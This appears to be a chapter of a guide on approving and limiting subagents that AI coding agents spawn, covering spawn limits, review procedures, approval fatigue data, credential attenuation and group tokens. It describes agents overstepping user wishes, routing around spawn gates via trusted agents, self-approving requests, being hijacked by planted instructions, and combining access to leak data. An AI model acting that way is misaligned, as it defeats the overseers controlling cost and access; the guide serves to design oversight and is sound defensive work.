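| Claude Code, agent teams | Off until someone enables it | No hard limit on teammates; no nested teams |
| OpenAI Responses API | Off until a programmer enables it | 3 at once; no fixed limit on total or depth |
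| OpenAI Agents API | Off until a programmer enables it | 6 at once |
| OpenCode | Available | One generation; no depth limit if the user lifts this |
| Hermes | Available | 3 at once; one generation |
| Mistral Vibe | Available for one type of subagent | 1 at a time; one generation |
| Gemini CLI | Available | 1 at a time; one generation on the local machine |
| OpenHands | Available | Subagents can start more and run in parallel |
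| OpenClaw | Available | Subagents can start more and run in parallel |
| Pi | Absent from the core | With the sample extension, 4 at once and 8 per call; no depth limit |
| Aider and Mini-SWE-Agent | Absent | No subagents |

The table omits Codex because its behaviour depends on which delegation mode the user chooses. A user can disable delegation, restrict it to explicit requests, or let the agent delegate proactively, either for a whole conversation or for a single turn. Codex's strongest reasoning setting comes with automatic delegation, so a user who chooses it for better reasoning may also get more agents. Codex can also start one subagent for each row of a spreadsheet file, so the number of agents depends on the length of a file that the person approving the job may never have opened.

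Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, comes closest to requesting approval for every new agent. In its default mode, it shows an approval dialog for each tool call, including calls that launch subagents. The dialog also has an "approve always" option, and a user who chooses it for subagents is no longer asked.

A company can't use any of these defaults to work out which spawns matter. Hermes will start three helpers whether they are reading log files or editing the payment code. To treat those cases differently, the company has to sort the requests itself.

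### A procedure for sorting requests

Five tests cover most of what could make a new agent dangerous or expensive:

1. Access: would the new agent get a file, password, tool or connection that the requesting agent doesn't have? If so, ask.
2. Reversibility: what is the worst thing it could do with its tools, whatever its task description says? If the company couldn't undo that, ask. Reading can count as irreversible, since nobody can take back a leaked card number.
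3. Spawning: could it start more agents? If so, remove that ability, or ask for approval of the whole branch at its largest possible size.
4. Lifetime: will it stop at a fixed time, or when the job ends? If not, ask.
5. Cost: multiply the hourly price by the longest time it could run. If the result doesn't fit in what remains of the allowance, ask.

A request that passes all five goes ahead under the allowance, and the harness records it. If the cost is also too small to need its own limit, logging alone is enough. Outright bans are for things the company would never approve, so that nobody can approve them by mistake.

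The strictest result applies, and a test that nobody can answer counts as failed. Similarly, in OpenHands, several checks can each rate the risk of an action, the harness uses the highest rating, and a check that breaks counts as high risk. One of those checks is the agent's own estimate. For spawns, the harness should answer the tests from the tool list, the settings and the prices, not from the agent's justification.

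Suppose the owner of the payment repair has approved five read-only helpers for six hours each, within the $200 budget, and none of them may start others. With the lead, that commits $144 and leaves $56. The lead could then make any of these requests:

| Request | What decides it | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five helpers to read copies of the logs, $120 | Passes every test | Permit within the allowance |
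| Waking a finished helper for five minutes, about $0.33 | Passes every test, at trivial cost | Permit and log |
| A sixth read-only helper, $24 | The allowance covers only five | Ask |
| A helper with the password to the live payment records, $24 | Access and reversibility | Ask |
| A helper that sends refunds to customers, $24 | Reversibility | Ask |
| A helper that can start five more, up to $144 | Spawning | Forbid, and offer one that can't |
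| A check that runs for an hour every night after the repair, $4 a night | Lifetime | Ask |
| An idle company server, free | Access | Ask |

Price is a poor guide to what needs approval. The lead can run the $120 batch without asking, but it has to ask before using the free server because it was never given access to it. It also has to ask about the nightly check, which is cheap per run but would use up the remaining $56 in fourteen nights and then keep running until somebody remembered to cancel it.

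The lead agent can often avoid needing approval by requesting less. If it requests, for a helper, a copy of the payment records with the customers' details removed, and the lead is already allowed to read that copy, the helper passes the access test. A company should tell the lead about the tests so that it can make a smaller request the first time.

### Where the sorting can go wrong

The tests cover one agent at a time, so they can miss the harm that two individually harmless agents could do together. Suppose one agent can read the payment records but can't reach the internet, and another can reach the internet but can't read the records. Each might pass the tests, but if they share a folder, the first can save a file there and the second can send it out. Before approving an agent, a reviewer has to check which other agents it can pass files and messages to, and judge their combined access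 as if a single agent had it.

A request can also change after someone has sorted it. Companies using Claude Code can attach scripts that answer permission requests and rewrite the details of the action. Anthropic reports that until a fix in April 2026, Claude Code didn't check the rewritten versions against those companies' lists of forbidden actions. The same problem would arise if a helper were approved as a log reader and then received a different model, more tools or a new task. The helper should go through the tests again after any of those changes.

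The order of the rules matters in some products. When several of OpenCode's permission rules match the same action, the last one applies, even if an earlier one is stricter. If a company forbids a type of subagent and then adds a broad "allow" rule below that one, the ban no longer applies.

Some products can't carry out every test when an agent is spawned. In OpenAI's Responses API, all the agents in a tree have the tools that the programmer configured for the request. The access test never fails, because no helper can have more tools than the lead, but even a log reader gets the lead's most dangerous tool. For the payment repair, the programmer would have to leave the refund function out of the request or have the application hold each refund for a person's approval.

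## Reviewing a request for more agents

When the company's rules require approval, the lead agent's request goes to a reviewer. The reviewer has to find out what the new agent would be, decide whether the job needs it, and send an answer to the waiting agent. The documentation for Paperclip, open-source software for running "companies" of AI agents, describes this process from start to finish. Paperclip's agents have job titles and managers, one agent is chief executive, and the human user acts as the board.

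### A hire in Paperclip

An agent that wants help in Paperclip asks to "hire" another agent. Paperclip instructs managers and the chief executive to make these requests, and tells the agents below them to ask their manager. The worked example in Paperclip's *Handle board approvals for hires* is a request for a backend engineer:

| Field | Entry in the example | What the reviewer can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
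| Name, role and title | Backend Engineer | Whether the company already has one |
| Manager | The agent acting as chief technology officer | Who will give the new agent its work |
| Capabilities | API endpoints and database migrations | How broad the job is |
| AI system, model and folder | Claude Sonnet 4.6, in a project folder on the user's computer | The price, and which files are within reach |
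| Monthly budget | $50 | The cost, if the agent stays for months |
| Originating task | The ID of the task that prompted the hire | Whether that task needs another agent |

The example has no end date. A hired agent stays in the company and has a monthly budget, so if the payment repair used five of them, somebody would have to remember to terminate them afterwards.

The next step depends on a setting called "Require board approval for new hires". If it is off, the new agent becomes active immediately and the request never reaches the board's queue. If it is on, Paperclip creates the new agent in a pending state and adds an approval request to the queue. A pending agent can't do anything. Paperclip doesn't wake it to work, give it any keys or load its skills.

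An agent's request looks the same whether or not a person will see it. Each company has its own setting for this, and an imported company keeps the setting it came with. A user who imports a company should check the setting before any agents run.

The reviewer sees a summary of the proposal, can open the full request, and can leave comments for the agent to read the next time it wakes. There are three possible decisions:

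- **Approve.** Paperclip activates the pending agent and wakes the requester. It also creates a monthly budget policy for the new agent, but only if the request included a budget above zero. A blank budget may look frugal, but it means that the approval sets no limit.
- **Reject.** Paperclip terminates the pending agent and wakes the requester with the decision and any note. The requester doesn't try again on its own.
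- **Request revision.** Paperclip saves the reviewer's note, and the requester changes the proposal on a later run and resubmits it.

Only the agent that made the request, or the board, can resubmit it. According to Paperclip's *Approvals*, a resubmission can replace the whole proposal. A reviewer who asked only for a smaller budget should therefore also reread the model, the folder and the capabilities.

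After a request is approved or rejected, Paperclip wakes the agent that made it and sends the approval's ID and the outcome. It may also include the IDs of linked tasks. The agent can then resume the work it had left waiting.

Exceeding a budget takes a separate kind of approval. When an agent's spending reaches a hard stop, Paperclip notifies the board, but the notice has no approve or reject button. The board has to handle the budget on the costs page, according to another Paperclip guide, also called *Approvals*. Agents can also send the board a general request with a title, a summary, a recommended action and a list of risks. Paperclip's sample request is for $80 a month of hosting and includes a warning that the cost may rise with usage.

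Keeping budgets and hires separate stops a manager from raising its own limit by hiring. But each new agent can bring its own budget, so five hires at $50 a month each add $250 a month to what the company may spend, unless a wider limit applies.

### NanoClaw's smaller gate

NanoClaw, another program for running groups of agents, asks for less information. According to NanoClaw's *Build a multi-agent team*, the first agent the setup program creates can create others without approval. By default, any other agent has to wait for approval, because instructions planted in something it read may have hijacked it. NanoClaw sends an approval card to an administrator of that agent's group or, if it can't reach one, to a global administrator or an owner. If it can't reach any of these people, the request fails.

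The sample card names the requesting agent and the new one, and shows that the new agent will have its own workspace. It doesn't show the new agent's instructions, model or cost, so an administrator has little information for deciding whether to approve the request.

A new agent can message the agent that created it, so a helper that isn't allowed to create agents may be able to get around the gate by asking the trusted first agent to create them. An operator can close that route by making NanoClaw hold every message on that connection until a person approves it.

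### Who may approve

An approval protects a company only if the approver has authority over the money or access involved and the applicant can't approve its own request. Paperclip gives agents and approvers different credentials. An agent can submit, revise and comment on a request, but deciding on it requires board access.

The board doesn't have to be a person, though. Paperclip's *Approval Commands* allows a decision by "a human (or board-authorized automation)", and an AI operator with access to the command-line tool can raise and resolve approvals. Automation is reasonable if it applies a rule that a person wrote, such as a pre-approved allowance. But if an AI operator approves its own request, nobody has reviewed it independently.

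Paperclip's command for approving a request lets whoever runs it enter the ID of the user credited with the decision, so a person's name in the log doesn't prove that the person decided. The company has to store the board's credentials where the agents can't read them, or an agent could approve its own hires.

According to Anthropic, a teammate agent in Claude Code can't answer a permission prompt or consent to anything on the user's behalf. An agent seeking the password to the payment records, for example, can't get it by persuading another agent to approve the request.

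Claude Code also has an auto mode, in which a classifier (a second model that labels each action as allowed or blocked) replaces most permission prompts. The classifier treats an approval relayed by another agent as untrusted, much as Claude Code treats claims of approval in a subagent's report. This guards against invented approvals and misunderstandings, such as a lead agent taking "good idea" as permission to start five agents.

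A teammate that has been refused an action can't hand it to another teammate, because otherwise the refusal would stop only the first agent to ask.

Plans are the exception, because the lead's session approves a teammate's plan automatically. The planning step still protects against hasty changes by making the teammate read before it edits, but protection against a bad plan has to come from the permission checks on the teammate's later edits and commands. If the user started the lead with those checks switched off, they are off for every teammate too, and both the plan and the edits go ahead unreviewed.

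In the payment repair, the budget owner should decide about spending, and whoever is responsible for the payment records should decide about access to them. The lead agent can reject a helper's request for five more agents or pass it on, but can't approve it because the lead has no authority to spend the budget.

### Does the job need more agents?

The reviewer also has to judge whether more agents would help. The best-known evidence in favour is Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). On the company's internal research test, a lead Claude Opus 4 agent with subagents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did 90.2% better than a single Opus 4 agent. One task was to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system split up the list, while the single agent searched slowly in sequence and never found the answer.

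The team also used far more computing. In Anthropic's data, agents used about four times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) as chats, and multi-agent systems used about fifteen times as many as chats, or nearly four times as many as a single agent. On a public test of web browsing, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance, and Anthropic concluded that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help to use enough tokens. A single agent allowed to use more tokens might have closed some of the gap.

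Early versions of the system also started 50 subagents for simple queries. Anthropic then added guidelines to the lead agent's instructions. Under these guidelines, a simple fact needs one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls, a direct comparison might need two to four subagents, and complex research might need more than ten. Training can also leave a model inclined to delegate, so a reviewer shouldn't assume that the number in a request reflects careful judgement.

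Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to separate the effect of a team from the effect of a bigger budget. They compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using nine models and six benchmarks, and gave both sides the same tools, instructions and computing budget. Averaged over everything, the teams did 0.3% worse, but the average hides huge differences between tasks:

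| Task | Single agent's success rate | Teams, relative to the single agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | Up to 80.8% better |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 39% to 70% worse |
| Fixing reported software bugs | 52.2% | 2% to 15% worse |

In financial analysis, one agent could read the news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. In Minecraft, each step depended on the one before. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item, while the team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to an inventory that everyone could already see. The software bug tasks are the most similar to the payment repair, but there were only 20 per configuration, so the small losses may be noise.

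Kim and colleagues also derived a rule of thumb that extra agents tend to make things worse if a single agent already succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, point out that the statistical relationship behind this rule doesn't survive a stricter correction, and that Kim and colleagues present the rule as a practical guide rather than a law.

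Yang and Shi tested the rule on customer service, with six models and about 7,950 simulated conversations. Each team had one agent to talk to the customer, one to use the database and one to advise on company policy, under a token limit based on the single agent's token use. The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. In their main analysis, it was 28 percentage points behind on average. Without the token limit, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times the tokens.

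Part of that gap may come from a flaw that Yang and Shi report in their own team of agents. The agent that planned the work never saw the exact descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent carried out only about a quarter of the planner's orders for changes exactly as written. The study is good evidence against that team, but it can't show how a better one would have done.

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) examines a choice closer to the one a reviewer faces. Agents built whole programs in Codex, using 30 tasks drawn at random from each of two benchmarks. A single agent either worked alone or could start up to 20 subagents at once. The subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, but the runs cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much. At equal cost, the single agent did as well or better.

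Subagents helped more on hard tasks, but the same benefit was often available with fewer resources. When asked to rebuild a database tool, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent stopped after passing 47% of the tests, and with subagents it reached 77%. A single agent reached 75% when it was also told to try every feature of the original program first and check its own version against the results. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88% alone, and subagents added only 2 points. Lyu and colleagues think much of the gain comes from extra checking, which newer models do more of without help.

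Other results are similar, with one partial exception. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared single agents with teams, using equal token budgets and three families of models. The single agents matched or beat the teams on questions that require several linked facts. *PACE* (2026) lists more such comparisons. In one, agents that sought a consensus used 2.1 to 3.4 times more tokens than self-correction did but were no more accurate. In *CooperBench* (2026), two coding agents that each built one feature did worse than one agent that built both. Success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

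The exception is *OpenCollab* (2026), in which two agents attempted the same coding task separately and a judge could choose between their solutions. On one benchmark, 18.58% of the tasks were solved only by the pair and 8.85% only by the single agent. A difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if the two were equally good. The pair also made two full attempts at every task, so any advantage may come from trying twice rather than from teamwork.

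An agent can also justify its request with a measure that has little to do with success. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, but total token use kept rising as the team grew. Low token use per agent would therefore be a poor reason to approve a team of eight.

On this evidence, the reviewer should ask what one agent could do with the same money, and whether the lead has tried checking its own work more thoroughly. More agents make the most sense when the parts of the job are independent, when the material won't fit in one context window, or when finishing sooner is worth paying for.

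### Approval by habit

Even a good reviewer can stop reading requests after the first few dozen. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most prompts are for harmless commands.

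An experiment in the August post gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

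The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was testing a feature of its own product. Even so, the fall from 17% to 5% is hard to explain without some kind of fatigue.

These figures change the calculations from the last section. If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of bad requests, asking once about the five helpers saves $1.63 on average instead of $12, too little to justify $5 of an engineer's time. For the helper with the password to the live payment records, the saving falls from $2,000 to $272, which still easily justifies the $5.

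One remedy is to ask reviewers less often, about larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those plan rejections surely reflect taste rather than danger, but they show that people engage with plans. One proposal for a team of five is therefore likely to get more attention than five prompts that each ask for one helper. The company can also test its reviewers, as Anthropic did, by occasionally inserting a request they should refuse and seeing whether they notice.

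Another remedy is to let software make the routine decisions. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026, so at a company on one of those plans, a classifier may already be making decisions the company expects a person to make. The classifier also checks each new subagent. It must do this before the subagent starts, because inside the subagent's session the lead agent's instructions take the place of the user's, so everything the lead ordered looks authorised.

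In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier mistakenly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for such cases could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Ambiguous cases may be much harder. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a miss rate of 81% in an outside test with 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios.

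In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The user might have approved something similar earlier, for example. The same mistake is easy to make with agents, since approval for five helpers can look like approval for a sixth. The harness can avoid it by counting the helpers and comparing the total with the number approved, which doesn't require interpreting anyone's words.

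After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code brings in the user. The same arrangement makes sense for requests to spawn agents, with a person deciding only those that the fixed limits and the allowance don't settle.

### The applicant writes its own case

An agent that requests more agents also explains why it needs them, and a capable model can write a convincing explanation for almost anything. Anthropic therefore withholds the explanation from the classifier, which sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's comments or tool results. When Anthropic tried including the comments and results, the classifier was worse at catching agents that had overstepped.

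This works for deciding whether an action is dangerous or authorised, but less well for deciding whether a job needs five helpers. The reasons for needing them are mostly in what the lead agent has found so far, so a reviewer has to take those findings into account.

The reviewer can check the agent's claims. The harness should supply the facts from its own records, including the number of agents already running and the remaining budget. The agent should fill in only the purpose and the evidence, with a link to the log or test result behind each claim. It also helps if the reviewer reads the facts first and the justification last, and opens at least one of the links.

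### The request for five helpers

Suppose the lead on the payment repair first asks for five helpers with its own tools, "until the bug is fixed". The reviewer sends this back with a note: "Read-only tools and copies of the logs. No spawning. Six hours at most. Show me what you have tried." The lead then submits this version, with invented details:

| Field | Entry | Filled in by |
| --- | --- | --- |
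| Requester | Lead agent, payment repair | Harness |
| Approver | The budget owner | Harness |
| Originating task | Stop the payment service from charging customers twice | Harness, with a link to the owner's message |
| New agents | Five, all reporting to the lead | Lead |
| Work | One suspected cause each: the retry code, repeated queue messages, double clicks at checkout, repeated notices from the card processor, and a billing job that runs twice | Lead |
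| Model | The same as the lead's | Harness |
| Access | Read and search the code, and read log copies without card details; no shell, internet access or spawning | Harness |
| Cost | 5 agents × 6 hours × $4 = $120 | Harness |
| Budget | $200, less $24 for the lead and $120 for the helpers, leaves $56 | Harness |
| End | After six hours, or when the job ends if that is sooner | Harness |
| Tried so far | The existing retry tests pass, and the logs from one bad day would fill most of the lead's context window | Lead, with links to both |
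| Expected result | The file and line that can cause a second charge, or the evidence that rules the cause out | Lead |
| Alternative | One agent checks the causes in turn, which takes longer | Lead |

The budget owner approves the request. The five causes are independent, so no helper has to wait for another, and the logs really are too long for one agent. The helpers only read, so they can't overwrite each other's changes or damage the payment service. The company can lose at most $120.

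If the work divides perfectly, as assumed earlier, using one agent instead of a team saves no money and takes 36 hours. But suppose the team costs 2.6 to 3.8 times as much as a single agent that does almost as well, as in Lyu and colleagues' random tasks. The single agent would then cost $38 to $55 and take roughly 9.5 to 14 hours. The team would cost about $89 to $106 more and finish 3.5 to 8 hours sooner, so each hour saved would cost about $11 to $31.

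That estimate is rough, since looking for a fault isn't the same as building a program. But if the double charges cost the company $50 an hour in refunds and staff time, the team is worth paying for on either calculation.

The owner attaches two conditions. First, once one helper finds the cause and the lead confirms it, the lead must stop the other four. Second, the approval covers only these five agents with these tools. Adding a sixth helper, using a more expensive model or accessing the live records needs a new request, even though $56 of the budget is unspent.

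The owner's decision note was: "Approved: five read-only helpers, six hours each, $120 at most. The causes are independent and the delay costs more than the helpers." If the fault had been on a test system with no real customers, the delay would have cost almost nothing. The owner should then have sent the request back and told the lead to work through the five causes alone, recording how it ruled out each one before starting the next.

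## Limiting what a new agent is allowed to do

The budget owner has approved five read-only helpers for the payment repair, but that approval is only a note in a record. A helper's access depends on the tools, credentials and permission settings that the harness gives it when it starts. The lead agent needs to edit the payment code, so if the harness copies the lead's settings into each helper, all five will be able to edit the code that the owner approved them only to read.

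For some risks, what each agent is allowed to do matters more than how many agents there are. For example, a single agent with access to the refund function can give money away, whereas thirty agents that can only read copies of logs may waste money but can't send it to anyone.

### The subset rule

Attenuation is the rule that an agent can narrow the authority it passes on but never widen it. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), which proposes a way to authorise agents, treats it as a subset rule: the recipient gets some of the delegator's permitted actions or resources, and nothing else. A new agent should also get no more than its task requires, so the full rule has two halves:

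child's rights ⊆ parent's rights ∩ rights the task needs

The symbol ⊆ means "contained in", and ∩ means "what the two have in common".

Suppose the lead may read and edit the code, run the tests and read the log copies. A helper that studies the retry code needs only to read the code and the log copies, so it gets only those two rights. Another helper might need the live payment records. The lead can't read those records, so it can't give the helper access to them, but the person responsible for them can grant it directly.

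If every generation follows the rule, a helper's helper can't reach anything the lead couldn't. The company can then limit what a whole tree of agents can reach by limiting the first agent.

Software can only enforce this if it can determine whether one right contains another. That is easy for "read one log file" and "read all log files", but hard for "fix small bugs" and "maintain the payment code". *Overlaying Governance* offers no general solution and leaves each field to define which rights contain which others. It's safest to write rights as lists of files and operations, with an expiry time.

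Somebody also has to decide what the task needs, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes doing so before the work starts. The delegator would specify the new agent's role, its resource limits and how often it must report. The delegator would also state how much freedom the agent has, from following strict instructions to breaking up a goal and pursuing parts of it as it sees fit. If nobody could check the result of a task, the delegator would have to keep splitting the task until somebody could check the result of each part.

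The five helpers fall at the strict end of that range. Each has to return a file and line, or evidence that rules out its suspected cause, and the lead can check either. The framework is still a proposal. *AESP* (2026), which maps it onto a payment protocol for agents, describes the framework as conceptual and notes that it leaves the implementation open.

### Shared credentials and the confused deputy

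The subset rule fails when agents share a password. Suppose the lead and all five helpers log in to the company's log store with the lead's password. The log store treats them as a single user, so it can't give one helper less access than another. The harness can withhold tools from a helper, but a helper that has a shell and finds the password can reach the log store without them. When the helper finishes, the company can't cancel its access without cutting off the others. An auditor also can't tell from the log store's records which agent read what.

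Sharing credentials with new agents is common because it's convenient. OpenAI's subagents inherit the lead agent's credentials and configured connections, and Barbaste and colleagues found that Hermes also passes the parent agent's credentials to its children.

Even with separate credentials, an agent can cause an action it isn't allowed to take by asking another agent to take it. Suppose the company also runs a customer support agent that may send refunds. A log-reading helper that may not send refunds finds a double charge and asks the support agent to refund the order. The payment system accepts the refund because the support agent has the right to send it.

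This is the confused deputy problem, named in a 1988 article by Norm Hardy. A deputy is a program that acts for others, and it becomes confused when it uses its own authority for a request that should have depended on the requester's. The helper may have been trying to do its task, or it may have been following an instruction planted in a log. The payment system checks only the support agent's credentials, so it treats both cases the same way.

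One remedy is for the deputy to act with the requester's authority. The support agent would present the helper's credential, which covers reading logs, and the payment system would reject the refund. The company could also tell the support agent to consider who is asking, but the protection would then depend on a model's judgement.

### What new agents inherit in current products

Claude Code launches a teammate without asking the user to confirm, so the teammate's starting permissions matter. According to Anthropic, teammates start with the lead's permission mode, which determines which actions need approval. The one exception is dontAsk, a mode that allows only pre-approved tools. Teammates don't inherit it, so a company that relies on it to restrict the lead has to check separately what the teammates can do.

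A user can't choose a different mode for each teammate at launch, but can change a teammate's mode afterwards. A better way to get a read-only teammate is to write a subagent definition in advance with a short list of tools. Claude Code limits the teammate to that list, but adds a messaging tool if the teammate runs inside the lead's terminal, even when the definition forbids messaging.

The same definition can give a teammate different outside connections depending on how the user displays the team. A teammate in its own pane uses the connections listed in its definition, while one inside the lead's terminal ignores those and loads the connections in the project and user settings.

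In OpenCode, by contrast, subagents inherit the parent's prohibitions and its rules about folders outside the project, according to Barbaste and colleagues. Suppose the owner forbids the parent to use the refund function and requires it to ask before running shell commands. A subagent can't use the refund function either, but "ask first" isn't a prohibition, so whether the subagent has to ask depends on its own rules. If those rules don't cover shell commands, it may be able to run commands that the parent would have to ask about, since OpenCode allows most actions inside a project by default. Inheriting prohibitions therefore keeps a subagent's permissions within the parent's only if the owner has written every limit on the parent as a prohibition.

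Hermes comes closer to the subset rule. It gives a child agent only tools that the parent also has, and withholds six even if the parent has them, including those for starting agents, writing to memory and scheduling work. Codex passes on the parent's command rules and sandbox, the operating-system protection that restricts file and network access. This keeps the child within the parent's limits but doesn't tailor those limits to the child's task.

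In Happier, a tool for running coding agents on several machines, an agent can't start a session with a higher permission mode than its own, according to Happier's *Agent autonomy*. Happier rejects such a request with an error instead of starting the session with lower permissions. The user can also set a lower limit for all sessions that agents start, though none is set by default. If the user sets this limit to read-only, an agent that can edit files can still delegate work, but the sessions it starts can't write.

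The comparison covers only permission modes, though, which are just part of an agent's authority. By default, an agent in Happier may also choose a different set of outside services for the new session. A child in a lower mode might therefore reach a service that its parent isn't connected to. For the payment repair, the owner should set the ceiling to read-only and turn off the option to choose different services, so the helpers keep the lead's connections.

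### A formal model of spawning

Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, wrote down what a harness should guarantee when one agent creates another, and then checked three open-source harnesses against it. In their model every subagent has exactly one parent, so the agents form a tree. Each subagent has a role, such as searching or checking, and each role has a list of permitted resources. The main rule is

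Access(b) ⊆ τ(ρ(b))

where b is the new agent, ρ(b) is its role and τ(ρ(b)) is the list of resources for that role. This is the half of the subset rule that concerns the task. Two further rules cover memory and stopping: a child may hold only the memory that its parent chose to pass on, and by default only its parent or the main agent may stop it.

Cai and colleagues found that the harnesses didn't reliably match a new agent's authority to its role. None of the three (OpenClaw, Hermes and Agent Zero) enforced a list of resources for each role. OpenClaw, the most permissive, gave subagents almost every tool by default, merged the parent's credentials into theirs, and could copy the parent's whole memory. One subagent could also stop another that it hadn't created.

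The other two harnesses had fewer of these problems, mostly because they had fewer features. Cai and colleagues warn that each new feature could introduce them, since neither harness has a general authorisation rule to prevent this. They found the same failures in OpenClaw with models from five other vendors, so changing the model wouldn't have fixed them.

They also found that a child agent keeps working from what it received at the start. If the owner tells the lead agent halfway through the repair that a folder is now off limits, child agents that are already running may never learn of it. So the owner has to withdraw the permission where the harness or the log store checks it.

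Cai and colleagues propose a central registry to prevent the excess access and the unauthorised stopping. When an agent starts another, the harness would record the new agent's rights, which couldn't exceed its parent's. Those rights would then stay fixed, and the harness would check every tool call against them. Cai and colleagues prove that an agent under such a registry stays within its recorded rights, and explain how this would have blocked both failures. The memory problems need separate measures. A child would receive only the parts of its parent's memory that suit its role. Before acting on any item, it would check a shared log to see whether the parent had since withdrawn it. Cai and colleagues don't measure how well these remedies work in practice.

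A registry also depends on someone writing sensible roles. If the list for "bug fixer" includes every tool the company owns, the rule allows a bug fixer to have all of them.

### Credentials that holders can only narrow

A harness can enforce the parent's half of the rule through the credential. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced a suitable kind of token for cloud services. Any holder can add restrictions to the token, but no holder can remove them.

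The method uses a function called HMAC, which turns a secret key and some text into a short code. Nobody can produce the right code without the key, or work backwards from the code to the key. Suppose the log store has a secret key K and issues a token for the log copies. The signature grows with each restriction:

s₀ = HMAC(K, token's ID)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "read only")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "expires at 15:00")

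The lead receives the ID, the first restriction and s₁. It adds the expiry time, calculates s₂ and gives the helper the ID, both restrictions and s₂. To remove the expiry time, the helper would need s₁, which it can't work out from s₂. The log store has K, so it can repeat the calculation and check the result against s₂. The lead can make this narrower token without contacting the log store.

Madden (2024) describes a system in which a token expires at the earliest of its original expiry time and any times that holders have added. A helper agent could add "expires at 18:00" to its token, but this wouldn't extend the token's life.

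Working software for macaroons exists, though Madden notes that macaroons have no formal standard and that people don't much like the best-known library. Macaroons also don't narrow a helper's permissions if the lead carelessly gives it the original token instead of a narrowed copy.

*SentinelAgent* (2026), a proposal aimed at US federal agencies, adds a record of who delegated to whom. Each token lists who gave it, who received it, what actions it permits and when it expires, and contains a fingerprint of the token before it in the chain. The first token comes from a human, so an auditor can trace an agent's authority back to a person.

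Limits on quantity also need a shared count. Suppose the lead's macaroon allows 100 reads of the log store, and the lead makes a copy for each of five helpers. Each copy still allows 100 reads, so the helpers can make 500 between them unless the log store counts their reads together.

### A limit for the whole group

*OAuth2.0 Extension for Multi-AI Agent Collaboration* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a limit on what all the agents on a task may do together. OAuth is a widely used standard for giving a program limited access to an account without handing over the password. Under the proposal, the server would issue a group token, which sets this combined limit, and a member token for each agent.

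Each member's resources and operations must lie within the group's, and the members' quotas can't add up to more than the group's quota. In the paper's example, the group may read and update two resources with at most 100 calls, while one member may only read one of them, with at most 20 calls. Five members with 20 calls each would use up the quota, and the server would refuse a token for a sixth. The lead is also supposed to cancel a member's token as soon as that member finishes its part of the task.

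The proposal is an experimental draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Huawei employees wrote the draft, which expires on 31 December 2026 and reports no implementation or tests.

A group limit also matters when two helpers are safe separately but not together. If one can read customer data and passes it to another that can message the card processor, the data can leave the company even though neither helper was approved to send it out. The second helper could do this innocently, by attaching a real customer's details as an example of the fault.

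Attenuation doesn't prevent this. A lead with both rights can give one to each of two helpers, so each helper has fewer rights than the lead, but together they still have both.

With a group token, the owner has to state the combined rights in one place. If the group may read customer data but not send messages, the server refuses to issue a token to the second helper, which needs to send them. But if the owner puts both rights in the group token, both helpers get their tokens, and one can still read the data while the other sends it out. The draft's checks compare lists and add up quotas. They can't express a rule that a group may use either right but not both together, so the owner has to decide whether to allow the combination.

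When a job needs both rights, the company can restrict what passes between the two helpers. This is difficult in a Claude Code team, where any teammate can message any other. In auto mode, the classifier reviews each message before Claude Code delivers it, but it can miss things.

### L3M's tree of authority and budget

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype harness from Amazon that combines several of these ideas. Every agent has a grant, which lists what it may do, and a budget, counted in calls to the model. A human writes the first grant. When an agent asks to start another, the harness refuses if the requested grant is wider than the parent's in any respect. An agent can't change its own grant, and the harness shows the model only the tools that its grant covers.

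An agent that creates helpers lends them part of its own budget. A lead agent with 1,000 model calls could lend 150 to each of five helpers and keep 250. If it then tried to lend 300 to a sixth, the harness would refuse. When a helper finishes, its loan goes back to the lead agent.

Eisenach and colleagues wrote L3M in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. They proved that a child's grant never exceeds its parent's when the child is spawned, and that a round of loans can't increase the total budget. The proofs cover individual checks in the code and don't establish that the whole system is safe. Humans can still widen a grant later or give one agent both private data and an open network connection.

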